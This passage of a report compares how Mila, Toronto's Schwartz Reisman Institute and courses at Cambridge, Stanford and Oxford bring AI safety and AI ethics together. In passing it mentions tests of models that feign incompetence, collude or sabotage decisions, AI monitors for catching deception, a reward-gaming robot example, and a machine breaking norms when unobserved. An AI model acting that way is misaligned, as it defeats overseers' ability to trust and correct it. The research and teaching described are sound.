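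In late May 2026 Mila agreed to develop open safety tools with ROOST, a non-profit that publishes such software for anyone to use. Mila (2026) said the partners would start with young people's mental health and later turn to violent extremism and the sexual exploitation of children. These plans should give safety engineers and researchers on social harm plenty to do together, but they don't include loss of control, the problem that made Bengio change direction.

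## Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute

AI safety researchers received the endowed chairs of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which a law professor had built at the University of Toronto. The institute already had lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, so the safety researchers had plenty of opportunity to work with them. At Mila, by contrast, the most ambitious project on catastrophic risk moved to a separate organisation.

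### The gift and the council of deans

In March 2019 the entrepreneurs Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the University of Toronto C$100 million, its largest donation until then. Times Higher Education's *Toronto gets record gift to study artificial intelligence* (2019) reports that the money would build and staff a two-tower complex for work on AI and other new technologies. The complex was also meant for start-ups and biomedical researchers. The university lists the institute's launch as another use of the gift. As at Oxford, the size of the gift does not indicate the institute's own budget.

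The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Strategic Plan 2021–2024* (2021) describes a governing council of deans, appointed by the university's president, that meets twice a year, approves the institute's strategy and budget, and appoints its director. In 2020–21 the council had eight deans, including those of law, engineering, medicine and social work, along with the heads of two other campuses and two vice-presidents.

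Several deans have a say in the Toronto institute and none controls it alone, whereas Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) depended on a single faculty. But the council's terms of reference don't mention promotion or departmental posts, so each department presumably still decides how much joint papers count.

### What the plan counted

The institute tried to get specialists talking before it expected them to write together. Its first research leads came from computer science, engineering, law, philosophy, biology and political science, and it chose them partly for their enthusiasm about other disciplines. They met regularly for several months and learned to explain their jargon to one another. The institute also planned to have staff help researchers find collaborators. Unlike a list of affiliates, these measures make it easier to find a partner, as the breakout rooms did in the Harvard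 experiment.

The gift agreement also set numerical targets. Within three years, affiliated scholars were to produce 50 papers and a book each year, and at least ten publications a year had to be co-written by a scientist and a scholar from the humanities or social sciences. The affiliates were also to win $1 million a year in outside funding by the third year, and their number was to grow from 25 to 50 within ten years.

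The target of ten joint publications a year counts collaborations between disciplines. A privacy paper by a lawyer and an engineer would count, but a paper by an alignment researcher and a fairness researcher who both work in computer science would not, even though it would be a collaboration between the safety and ethics communities. The target therefore can't be compared directly with the two or three joint papers per decade that would be respectable for safety and ethics researchers at a small institute.

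The plan's examples were mostly about ethics and regulation. They included facial recognition, discrimination, the concentration of wealth in technology companies, and the question of why the law requires seatbelts in cars but not fair algorithms. The plan also raised the question of how to align AI with human goals. Its list of comparable institutes included AI Now in New York and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose name was the plan's only reference to existential risk.

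### Alignment as an incomplete contract

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and management, became the institute's first director and first holder of the Schwartz Reisman Chair in August 2019. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019), she called technologies "a means to an end", the end being a fairer and safer world. She had already connected law with AI safety in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, her 2018 paper with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell.

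Nobody can write a complete contract, one that states what each party must do in every possible situation, because people can't foresee them all and listing even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Contracts work anyway because courts, customs and shared expectations fill the gaps. A reward function, the rule that scores a machine's behaviour during training, is incomplete in the same way, since its designers can't list everything they care about. Unlike an employee, the machine can't use customs to fill these gaps unless somebody supplies them.

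Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a robot that carries boxes across a room. Suppose it earns one point per box. It can move 20 boxes an hour by going straight across, or 18 if it walks around a vase that someone has left in the way. The reward function doesn't mention vases, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. The designers then change the rule:

reward = boxes carried − 5 × vases broken

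Now the direct route earns 15 points and the detour earns 18, so the vase is safe. The next day somebody leaves a laptop on the floor. The reward function has no term for laptops, so the direct route again earns 20.

A removal worker paid by the box would have the same incentive, and a contract that also didn't mention the laptop. She would still walk around it, because she knows the owner could claim damages, her employer might dismiss her and other people would think her careless. She can work this out even for an object nobody has warned her about. Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell conclude that alignment researchers should try to build machines with a similar ability to predict what a community would permit, instead of relying only on better reward functions.

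Under this argument, lawyers and social scientists have a substantive role in alignment because they study how communities make and enforce norms, and engineers have to build something different. It should rank near the top of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scale of integration. However, Hadfield made the argument before the institute existed, so it helps more to explain why the university wanted her than to show what the institute achieved.

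The main safety objection is that a machine can know a norm without obeying it. People follow norms partly because others can punish them and partly because they care. A capable machine might predict perfectly that its owner would object, and still break the rule whenever nobody was watching. Designers could train it to avoid anything it expects people to condemn, but they would then have to check that it had learned to avoid the act itself, not just getting caught.

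Ethics researchers have reason to ask whose norms the machine would learn. Employers' customs have often favoured white applicants, and a hiring system that filled the gaps in its instructions with those customs would discriminate. A defender can answer that the machine could also learn how courts and legislation overrule bad customs, though this helps only where the law is better than the custom. Some situations also have no settled norm, for instance when thousands of copies of one AI system make the same decision at once. New forms of regulation, an interest of Hadfield's that recurs throughout the strategic plan, are a partial answer, because regulators could write norms where none exist.

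### Two chairs for AI safety

Hadfield gave up the directorship in December 2023 but remained chair until the following June. Kelly Lyons, a professor in the Faculty of Information, served as interim director. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024), a new director and two new chairs started on 1 July 2024. Lie, an expert on computer security, became director for four years. The university split Hadfield's chair into two and appointed Roger Grosse and David Duvenaud, both computer scientists, for five years each.

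The university gave both chairs to people known for AI safety, though it could have split them between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The announcement praised their work but didn't give the selection criteria or say who chose them. Under the 2021 terms of reference, the council of deans appointed the director, who was also to hold the chair. Even if the council made the 2024 appointments, that would be weak evidence that safety and ethics researchers had hired jointly, because its members represented faculties.

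The change was less abrupt than it looks, because the institute was already open to work on AI safety under Hadfield. Grosse was an affiliate by 2021, when his talk *How can deep learning research inform long-term AI safety?* opened the institute's seminar year. He argued that people might lose control of systems far more capable than themselves, and that it would be unsafe to wait for the problem to appear before dealing with it. The institute also credits Sheila McIlraith, a computer scientist and associate director, with steering it towards AI safety.

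Lie has made AI safety the main aim of his directorship. He said in the University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* that he wanted Toronto to be the primary place in Canada, and perhaps in the world, for discussion and research on the subject. Lie (2024) repeated the aim in *Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute*. He believes security experts can help because they are used to systems that behave unexpectedly.

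He is also a good example of what the institute was meant to encourage. He and the legal scholar Lisa Austin, both among its first research leads, have worked together on digital privacy and on data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it describes. Their work crosses a hard disciplinary boundary, but privacy is a standard concern of AI ethics, so it doesn't connect the two communities as a joint study of loss of control would.

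### Working for Anthropic

When the university announced their chairs, Grosse and Duvenaud were both also working at the AI company Anthropic. Grosse had helped its alignment team develop a safety tool. Duvenaud led its alignment evaluation team and has also advised the AI company Cohere, according to LawZero's *David Duvenaud*. By October 2025 he had finished his time at Anthropic, which the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *The big picture of LLM dangerous capability evals* calls an extended sabbatical.

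The main argument for such ties is access. A university group can rarely examine the newest models from the inside or pay for the computing that large experiments need. Duvenaud's team tested whether models would pretend to be incompetent, collude with each other or sabotage people's decisions. He could then teach students in Toronto what he had learned. Grosse thinks companies benefit too, because academics can ask basic questions that no company needs answered for its next product.

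The case against concerns independence. Duvenaud said the institute should be credible when it helps governments decide on AI policy, and he sits on a group that advises the Canadian government on AI safety. An official might reasonably ask how far to trust advice about AI companies from somebody who recently worked for one. The company may also influence which questions seem important. The tests Duvenaud's team ran concerned catastrophic misalignment, and a fairness researcher would have chosen different ones.

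Neither man has behaved like a company spokesman. The announcement for Duvenaud's lecture described the present plan, mostly to test whether models could cause catastrophic harm, as having "obvious problems". At a panel discussion on AI safety in Toronto, Grosse said that developers' requests for trust are not a good basis for policy, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI experts tackle questions about AI safety, ethics during panel discussion*. These remarks don't remove the conflict of interest, which would be easier to judge if the institute published what its chairs earn from companies and which projects the companies fund.

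### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Duvenaud and five others published *Gradual Disempowerment*. His co-authors included Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI, and David Krueger, who now works at Mila. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system ever rebelling. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. **Institutions depend on people.** Economies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This dependence gives institutions a reason to look after people, in addition to deliberate controls such as elections and consumer choice.
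2. **AI weakens the dependence.** If machines do most jobs better and more cheaply, firms and states no longer need most people's labour or judgement.
3. **Competition makes it hard to stop.** A firm that keeps its human managers loses to one that replaces them, and a state that restrains its firms may fall behind its rivals.
4. **The losses reinforce each other.** People without wages have less influence as customers. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the state, while AI-made culture changes what voters want.

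For example, a government that wants to break up peaceful protests needs police officers who will obey, and sometimes they refuse. If machines did the policing, citizens would lose that protection even if the constitution and voting laws stayed the same. This could happen even if no machine sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

Most of this would be familiar to an ethics researcher. *Gradual Disempowerment*, like the FAccT paper on agentic systems that Krueger had helped write, starts from concerns about companies and officials whom nobody can hold to account. It extends those concerns into an argument about existential risk.

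It also describes humanity as a single group that is about to lose its influence, and ethics researchers may well object to that. Many people already have little influence over markets or governments. Someone who studies discrimination would want to know who loses power first and who gains it in the process, and might point out that humanity includes the owners of AI companies.

The mechanism is also open to doubt. Richards and colleagues' point about robotics applies here too, because slow progress would give people time to respond. States also look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, who keep their votes and receive a great deal of public money. Duvenaud and his co-authors could reply that pensioners have working relatives and live in an economy that still depends on people, so their treatment isn't good evidence about a world in which hardly anybody's labour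 matters.

Duvenaud presented the argument at the institute's annual conference in May 2025, with McIlraith moderating. He said that dealing with the problem would require understanding "our entire civilization", according to the institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2025 explores new frontiers in AI research* (2025). If he is right, computer scientists need historians, lawyers and sociologists for the central part of the work.

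### A workshop where speakers did reply

Two months later, Duvenaud and colleagues held a workshop, with the institute's support, on what society might look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen talks. In one, Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe and argued that competition over technology can push states to reduce the protection they give their own citizens. Liam Patell of the Centre for the Governance of AI responded with a game theory model in which, under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, the rivalry can settle into a pattern that preserves citizens' welfare.

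Patell's reply bears on the third step of *Gradual Disempowerment*, because it identifies conditions under which competition need not be so destructive. But the two speakers disagreed within a community that already takes such scenarios seriously. Both were discussing states after AGI, and Patell's centre grew out of Dafoe's old team at FHI.

Other talks came from law and democratic theory. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar at the University of British Columbia, compared badly behaved corporations with misaligned AI, an approach close to Hadfield's. No speaker on the programme argued that planning for AGI is a mistake. Duvenaud said that nobody had yet proposed a plausible future after AGI in which human interests were respected, and he wished the speakers had made more precise predictions.

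### One term of seminars

The institute's weekly seminar is open to everyone and mostly takes place online. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series continues in fall 2025 with leading voices* (2025) announced ten speakers. The lineup looks balanced between the two communities, under the definitions used for them.

| Date in 2025 | Speaker | Subject | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Clune | Algorithms that keep inventing new solutions | Neither |
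| 24 September | Bastani | Whether chatbots harm pupils' learning | Ethics |
| 1 October | Kuzminykh | How people talk with AI agents | Neither |
| 8 October | Calo | A method for studying law and technology | Neither |
| 15 October | Duvenaud | Tests for dangerous abilities | Safety |
| 22 October | Salib | Rights for AI systems as a protection for people | Safety |
| 5 November | Suchman | Automated warfare | Ethics |
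| 12 November | Katyal | Private control over art and AI | Ethics |
| 19 November | Knox | Aligning learning machines with human goals | Safety |
| 26 November | Sevi | A chatbot that informs voters | Ethics |

Some of these labels are debatable, since Clune's talk, for instance, was also due to touch on safety. Knox seems to have postponed his talk, because the recordings in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Seminar Series* show him speaking in January 2026 on harmful traits of AI companions.

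Duvenaud and Lucy Suchman, a sociologist who has studied since the 1980s how people deal with machines, spoke three weeks apart. The announcements of their talks show how differently they approached AI. Duvenaud started from the possibility that AI systems will be powerful enough to deceive and sabotage, and described ways to catch them, including using some AI systems to monitor others. Suchman wanted to resist the idea that AI is the driving technology of our age. Her case is an American project to link the data and command systems of the armed forces, which she describes in the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Closed worlds and the constitutive outsides of artificial intelligence*. She argues that such projects rest on a fantasy of total control and treat their human targets as less than human.

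Suchman could have asked Duvenaud whether talk of dangerously capable machines helps to sell them to armies, and he could have asked her whether a weapon that works badly today gives any assurance about one built in ten years. Their concerns also overlapped, since Duvenaud's last topic was how to keep institutions aligned with human interests, and the army Suchman discussed is an institution that may not be aligned with them.

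Neither announcement refers to the other speaker, and the format, a 45-minute talk followed by questions, doesn't invite a reply. McIlraith moderated both talks and had the best chance of putting one speaker's argument to the other, though the programme doesn't show whether she did. On paper, the two speakers shared only a series and a moderator, which fits the description of compartmentalised coexistence.

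Two talks in winter 2026 each came closer to joining the two subjects in a single session. The title of Kate Larson's talk included the phrase "fair and diverse alignment" and the question of who decides what AI values, which is also a difficulty for Hadfield's proposal. Zhijing Jin spoke on safety risks that emerge when several language models interact. An ethics researcher could learn more about alignment from Larson's talk than from separate talks by Duvenaud and Suchman.

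### The annual conference

The institute designed its conference, Absolutely Interdisciplinary, to get speakers to respond to each other in a way that a seminar does not. It planned to pair a technical researcher with someone from another field to discuss a common question. In 2025 this worked fairly well for safety and ethics. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, co-author of the study of how the two literatures treat each other, discussed regulation with Nitarshan Rajkumar, who helped found the British government's AI safety institute. Sara Hooker of Cohere then argued against the idea that regulators can judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it. Grosse moderated her talk.

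A year later, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2026* listed fourteen speakers and moderators for 13 May, including Lie and McIlraith but neither of the two safety chairs, Grosse and Duvenaud. The sessions covered AI companions and persuasion, how to measure a machine's mental abilities, trust in automated decisions, and misinformation. Only the session on mental abilities included safety and alignment among its questions. Its speakers were José Hernández-Orallo of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre and Raphaël Millière, an affiliate of Oxford's ethics institute.

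The chairs' absence in one year proves little, since they may have been busy or the organisers may have wanted a change after 2025. But if Lie wants Toronto to lead the discussion of AI safety, it is odd that both of his safety chairs are missing from his main conference.

The 2026 format still encouraged people to answer each other. The journalist Kashmir Hill gave the opening lecture on people's relationships with chatbots, then returned to respond to two psychologists and social scientists who study empathy and persuasion. The institute could easily pair Duvenaud with Suchman in the same way.

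The institute also helped to present a much larger public event, "Who's Afraid of AI?". The institute's *What's Happening* describes a meeting of artists, technologists and scholars about culture and creativity. The main speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a member of the institute's advisory board who is famous for warning about AI, and Fei-Fei Li, who has called fears of extinction overblown. This choice suggests the organisers wanted a range of opinion.

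### Fellowships, papers and one philosopher

The graduate fellowships may do more than the public events, because the fellows are still choosing their subjects. The institute made engagement across disciplines a central criterion for selecting them. In April 2026 the fellows organised a workshop, "Designing Responsible Futures", which covered operational safety, community participation, worker-led governance and democratic principles. These topics were relevant to both safety engineers and labour researchers. It will take several years to find out whether any of the fellows write together.

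A later edition of *What's Happening* reports that the institute's members had 13 papers accepted at the 2026 FAccT conference, on subjects including alignment and privacy. They also had 24 papers and seven position papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, on subjects ranging from AI safety to legal compliance. Twenty-two members took part in a large meeting on the social study of science and technology. These totals show that both communities are active in Toronto, but not whether the people at FAccT and the people at ICML ever write papers together. The institute could easily check, since it already tracks joint publications.

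The policy work has a similar gap. Beth Coleman, who studies technology and culture, led a white paper on trust in AI, which *What's Happening* presents as a problem for many disciplines, not just a technical one. Alignment researchers ask when people should trust a system that may be deceiving them, so Grosse or Duvenaud would have been a natural co-author. In the work the institute advertises, no paper or brief by either of them with one of its ethics researchers stands out.

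The philosopher Karina Vold connects existential risk and AI ethics more than anyone else at the institute. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Speakers* lists her projects as including frameworks for the ethical design of AI systems and an evaluation of the arguments for existential threats from AI. She moderated the panel on which Grosse and McIlraith discussed existential risk and bias in language models, and she co-leads a partnership against racism in AI systems. Before coming to Toronto she was a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, so she probably brought this combination of interests with her.

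Vold and another of the institute's research leads, Ashton Anderson, are running a three-year, US$3.6 million project with Louis Tay of Purdue University. They want to know how to design AI that supports people's well-being over many years instead of satisfying them for a few minutes. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user harms that user now and also pursues a badly chosen goal, so the project gives ethics and safety researchers a common problem. The project is Toronto's best candidate for a joint programme because it has its own funding and leaders from within the institute, although neither of the safety chairs is among them.

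## Graduate courses that teach both subjects

A course counts as mixed only if its syllabus and its staff each cover both AI safety and AI ethics. Cambridge has three master's degrees in these subjects, and each only partly meets this standard. Two are in AI ethics but also cover some catastrophic risk. The third is in global risk and covers AI as one danger among several.

### Cambridge's three master's degrees

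The Leverhulme Centre runs the MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data and Algorithms, a nine-month, full-time degree. The University of Cambridge expects students to attend one core module, which introduces the ethics of AI, and at least four of eight electives. The core takes 12 hours and each elective six, so a student can complete the taught part in 36 hours. Most of the work is writing two essays and a dissertation of up to 12,000 words, which counts for half the final mark.

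The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists bias, race, gender, inequality, alignment and existential risk among the topics of its *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*. Students can build a personal "stream" from their electives and essay subjects. The centre's examples include one stream on safety and governance and another on ethics, justice and society, but students don't have to combine the two. Essays aren't tied to modules, so a student could write about biased policing all year. The classes might still push that student to engage with other views, since they include debates and "anti-debates", in which speakers try to reach the truth together instead of trying to win.

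The electives change every year. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *MPhil elective modules 2023 2024* lists eight. Five were on ethics, covering gender; race and colonialism; auditing algorithms for bias; the ethics of prediction; and human-centred design. Two were on safety, and one was on whether machines could have rights. A student who took the minimum of four could avoid safety but not ethics. Of the 70 possible sets of four, 55 covered both subjects and 15 contained no safety module. Students don't choose at random, though, and those who most needed the other subject were presumably the least likely to pick it.

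The staff that year were more mixed than the rules required. Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, both of CSER, taught AI governance through a role-playing game about the arrival of very powerful AI, which they had also used with officials and company managers. John Burden, who has also worked at CSER, taught the module on testing AI systems for their capabilities and safety. Stephen Cave and Kerry McInerney taught the module on race and colonialism. Existential-risk and ethics researchers therefore taught the same students, which is stronger evidence of collaboration than most of Cambridge's joint announcements provide. But the Leverhulme Centre had launched the degree before the university created the Institute for Technology and Humanity, so this shared teaching can't be credited to the merger.

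The older degree is the part-time Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society, which was going into its fourth year when the institute opened. Its students, many of whom work in technology companies, law or public services, come to Cambridge for four separate weeks and do the rest online. There are no electives, so the whole class takes the second module, which covers privacy, fairness, safety, accountability and "the relationship between the near- and long-term challenges of AI". Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone would object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", but every student has to consider how the two sets of concerns are related, which the MPhil doesn't guarantee.

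The MSt is weaker on staff. The university describes eight teachers for the students who began in September 2025 and are now in their second year. Their subjects include social inequality, the philosophy of mind, the history of computing and the regulation of AI in public services. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk. Guest speakers also record lectures for the course, and some may work on catastrophic risk, but a recorded lecture gives students no chance to argue with the speaker.

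The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) offers an MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience. The University of Cambridge requires students to take two core modules on the fundamentals and frontiers of the subject (24 hours of teaching in total), an eight-hour module on methods for studying possible futures, and at least four electives. CSER's *Course Content*, an earlier outline, lists five sources of risk: AI, biosecurity, environmental change, natural catastrophes and nuclear security. With so much to cover, the core modules can't spend long on AI, and the list does not include discrimination by algorithms.

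The degree makes students examine existential-risk research critically. According to the University of Cambridge, they should learn about the range of perspectives on such risks, judge proposals from different ethical points of view and understand the pitfalls of irresponsible research. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's critique of the techno-utopian approach would fit well in that part of the course and introduce students to some of the ethics community's complaints about power and representation, though not to its research on AI systems.

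The published requirements for the two MPhils include no rule on whether students of one may take the other's modules for credit. Students on both are encouraged to attend lectures elsewhere in the university. This is more useful to the ethics students, who can sit in on a class about catastrophic risk and then write an essay on the subject. The global-risk students must base their two main essays on their own degree's modules, so they would mostly have to wait until the dissertation to use what they learned in an ethics class. The University of Cambridge explicitly allows CSER's doctoral students to audit modules in the global-risk MPhil and in other departments if their supervisor and the module's convenor agree.

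In September 2026 the university opened applications to both MPhils for October 2027 entry, so it evidently plans to keep them as separate degrees.

### Taught together, as a guest week, or side by side

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes a jointly taught Stanford course in which one group of students studies both subjects with the same teachers. The four teachers are Nate Persily, a law professor; Rob Reich, the political philosopher and HAI senior fellow; and two computer scientists, Sanmi Koyejo and the doctoral student Anka Reuel. Reich had spent the previous year as an adviser to the US AI Safety Institute, and Koyejo works on trustworthy AI. Reuel helped to lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Stanford Law School lists the same four for autumn 2026, so the course should be running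 now.

A guest lecture is easier to arrange, because the main teacher needs to find only one colleague for one afternoon. Stanford University offered Introduction to AI Safety in autumn 2024, and one of its 19 scheduled classes had ethics in the title (Stanford University, 2024). Jared Moore gave that class as a guest lecture on AI ethics and aligning AI with several values at once. According to Stanford, the regular teacher was Max Lamparth, a postdoctoral fellow at the Stanford Center for AI Safety and at CISAC. The course was not limited to graduate students.

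Lamparth's course covered more ethics than one guest lecture suggests. Its description mentions fairness and the limits of training data. Its diversity policy points out that white men from rich countries wrote much of the literature on existential risk, and encourages students to consider how an author's position shapes the author's views. Cremer and Kemp make a similar point. A teacher who took the policy seriously could raise the ethics community's criticisms in any week, not just during a guest lecture.

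An ethics course can also include safety as a guest topic. *CS 512*, a graduate course on the ethics of computing and AI taught outside the five universities, covers moral theories, fairness, privacy and accountability before it reaches safety and alignment in lesson 15. Students practise one safety method in a group assignment on red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. But one lesson leaves little time for the argument that AI could escape human control, which takes several steps and is easy to caricature.

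In the third design, a university offers two separate courses and students choose between them. Stanford University's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is a technical course on how to get an AI to do what its operator intends when it is much smarter than people. According to its description, the course won't address problems such as bias in AI products, misinformation and how to combine different people's conflicting preferences. A separate Stanford course teaches students to detect and reduce algorithmic bias, make models easier to explain, and prove what such techniques can't achieve.

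A short course can reasonably leave things out, and students who take both courses will learn more about each subject than they would from a guest lecturer. But what a course excludes also affects how students understand alignment. If the course assumes the machine has one operator and sets aside conflicts between people, the class doesn't have to discuss whose intentions count, which is where many ethics researchers would start. A student who takes only the alignment course may not notice the omission.

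Princeton University's *AI Safety & Alignment* leaves fairness off its reading list for a similar reason, with the explanation that it is an important topic and the main subject of other courses there. Princeton therefore teaches the two subjects in separate courses. Cambridge separates them on a larger scale, into two MPhils, though the ethics degree includes some safety.

### One syllabus, lecture by lecture

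Stanford's governance course has 20 lectures in ten weeks. The table below classifies each lecture from its summary and readings, using the same definitions of safety and ethics as for research. A lecture counts as "both" if it covers large-scale dangers from advanced AI and also rights, fairness or the social effects of systems in use. A week counts as "both" if its two lectures together cover both subjects.

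| Week | Monday | Wednesday | Whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competing visions of AI: both | How societies governed earlier technologies: neither | Both |
| 2 | How the models work: neither | Bias and fairness: ethics | Ethics |
| 3 | Democracy and disinformation: ethics | Privacy: ethics | Ethics |
| 4 | European law: both | American law: safety | Both |
| 5 | Regulation in the rest of the world: neither | Jobs and competition: ethics | Ethics |
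| 6 | Hardware and energy: both | National security: safety | Both |
| 7 | Governance inside companies: both | Evaluating models: both | Both |
| 8 | Data, transparency and access: both | Copyright and free speech: ethics | Both |
| 9 | AI agents: safety | Being human, and AI companions: neither | Safety |
| 10 | Antitrust and defamation: ethics | Ethics, existential risk and the future: both | Both |

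In total, three lectures are on safety, six on ethics, seven on both and four on neither. By week, the counts in the same order are one, three, six and zero. Some of the labels are debatable. The first lecture is mostly about how dangerous AI will become, the one on evaluation is mainly about method, and one could treat copyright and defamation as ordinary legal subjects. With a stricter definition, the lecture counts would be four for safety, four for ethics, five for both and seven for neither. Either way, the course never spends long on safety or ethics alone, and it combines them most often when discussing practical decisions, such as whether a company should release a model.

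In the lecture on hardware, students read about the electricity that data centres use and the carbon they emit, which many ethics researchers study. They also read about compute governance, the idea that governments could supervise dangerous AI by controlling access to the chips needed to train it, which appeals to safety researchers. Both groups need to know who owns the chips and how many there are, so the same disclosure rules would help with measuring emissions and detecting secret training runs.

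The readings often disagree. Students must read *AI 2027* for the first lecture, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and humanity may lose control. They also read *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. In the readings for the class on American law, Sara Hooker criticises rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Lennart Heim explains what such thresholds are good for. The class on access includes the marginal-risk paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, along with an assessment of the dangers of open models and the alternatives to releasing them.

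The final lecture has the two readings most relevant to both communities. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that AI policy follow the scientific evidence, while Stephen Casper and colleagues warn that waiting for strong evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing. The same dispute over the burden of proof makes safety researchers wary of marginal risk. It also applies to ethics, since a company accused of discrimination can demand more evidence before it changes its product.

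Most of these disagreements are about how fast AI will develop and which rules would work. The more bitter dispute is over attention and money, and no reading appears to focus on whether talk of extinction harms people already hurt by AI. The six readings on fairness cover only that subject, and include Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that several reasonable definitions of a fair risk score generally can't all hold at once. A teacher could easily add a reading by one of the critics who tie AI safety to eugenics and a reply from someone like Häggström. That would bring the course closer to critical bridging, because students would have to discuss the accusations that keep the two communities apart.

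The course covers existential risk in its first and last lectures. Persily and colleagues don't expect law students at the last one because it falls during the law school's reading period. They also note that its readings come from two earlier sessions that have since been combined. The 90-minute class has 16 readings, including a philosophical chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a review of the evidence for existential risk, two studies of whose opinions language models reflect, and a short story by Ursula Le Guin.

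### What the students have to write

The assessed work in Stanford's course draws on several disciplines but does not have to cover both subjects. Students from outside the law school write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words and, in groups of up to three, a policy memo. They also design a way to test a model for a capability such as deception, persuasion or fairness. Each assignment is worth 30% of the grade, and attendance makes up the rest. A student could do all three on deception or all three on fairness. Law students write a research paper of at least 25 pages on any topic within the course's subject, so they can also choose to cover only one of the two.

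This distinction also limited Toronto's target for joint publications. An engineer who has to write philosophy for the first time crosses a disciplinary boundary, but can do so without considering the other community's main concern. A small change to the testing assignment could bring the two communities' concerns together. Students could design one test for fairness and another for deception, then decide which the government should pay for first. They would then have to weigh a well-documented harm against a more speculative one.

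Cambridge's MSt comes closer to requiring both subjects. Its students write a 4,500-word essay for the module on ethical and societal challenges, but they do not have to answer the question about near- and long-term concerns. The essay is worth 14% of the final grade.

HAI's part in the Stanford course seems small. Stanford Law School's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cross-lists the course with communication, computer science, global studies, international policy and political science. Students can therefore get credit for it through several departments and programmes, which is often difficult with interdisciplinary courses. Reich and Koyejo both have ties to HAI, which may have helped them meet, but those ties are too loose to count the course as HAI's achievement.

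### Courses at Oxford and Toronto, and teachers from Montreal

In October 2025 Fazl Barez taught *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day course at Oxford. Any student of the university could attend the lectures, but the afternoon labs were for doctoral students in a programme on autonomous machines. The first three days were on deception, training methods and ways of looking inside a model. The fourth was on "sociotechnical aspects", with sessions on governance, security and the economic effects of transformative AI. No session covered fairness, discrimination or privacy, and the only required report was about one way alignment can fail.

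Barez's course is therefore a safety course rather than one that teaches both subjects. The word "sociotechnical" in the title of Thursday's programme could mislead, because all three sessions treat society as something that advanced AI will disrupt or that must control AI. Someone from the university's Institute for Ethics in AI could have led one of those sessions and asked the engineers whose values their training methods encode.

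Two of the guest teachers were Yoshua Bengio and David Krueger, safety researchers from Montreal. They taught graduate students at Oxford alongside Robert Trager and Marta Ziosi, who work on AI governance there. This does not show whether Bengio and Krueger also teach with Mila's fairness researchers. A shared course at the Université de Montréal or McGill would be much better evidence of Mila's contribution to teaching than a day at Oxford.

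Toronto appears to teach the two subjects in separate courses. *About This Course* (2024) describes a winter 2024 graduate course on alignment that was probably taught there. Students presented well-studied topics such as robustness. The instructor lectured on the rest, and warned that most of those topics had never been part of a course like this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reports that one of its affiliates, L. K. Bertram, teaches a history course that uses the steam engine, the telegraph and the railway to explain how new technologies redistribute power. A student who took both courses would be well prepared to think about gradual disempowerment, but would have little help connecting them.

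Toronto's informal teaching may be more mixed, at least in name. The University of Toronto has a page on AI safety for its computer science department, the Schwartz Reisman Institute and the Vector Institute, another AI research centre in the city. The page lists fairness as a topic of AI safety, alongside robustness and badly specified tasks, and invites people to join a mailing list and a reading group. This definition is so broad that an AI safety reading group could spend a term on fairness or never discuss it.

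### A textbook for both subjects

Teachers who want to combine the subjects can use *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. The book has eight chapters in three parts. The first surveys catastrophic risks and explains how AI works. The second covers safety, with chapters on single AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems. The third, on ethics and society, covers machine ethics, collective action problems and governance.

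The order of the chapters reflects the author's priorities. The book starts with how AI could cause a catastrophe and reaches ethics in the sixth chapter, which covers fairness alongside law, well-being, preferences and moral uncertainty. That chapter is largely about which values a beneficial AI should follow. Most ethics researchers study other questions, such as who loses a job or a benefit payment because of a faulty system, and who has the power to fix it. They could reasonably object that the book presents moral philosophy for machines as AI ethics.

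A good defence of Hendrycks's approach is that the chapters on safety engineering and complex systems treat accidents as products of organisations as well as machines, which is close to how ethics researchers explain the biased health-care algorithm. A teacher could start there, with a failure that both communities recognise, and assign the chapter on catastrophic risks later. A mixed course would still need other readings on discrimination and surveillance.

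### Does mixed teaching change what people research?

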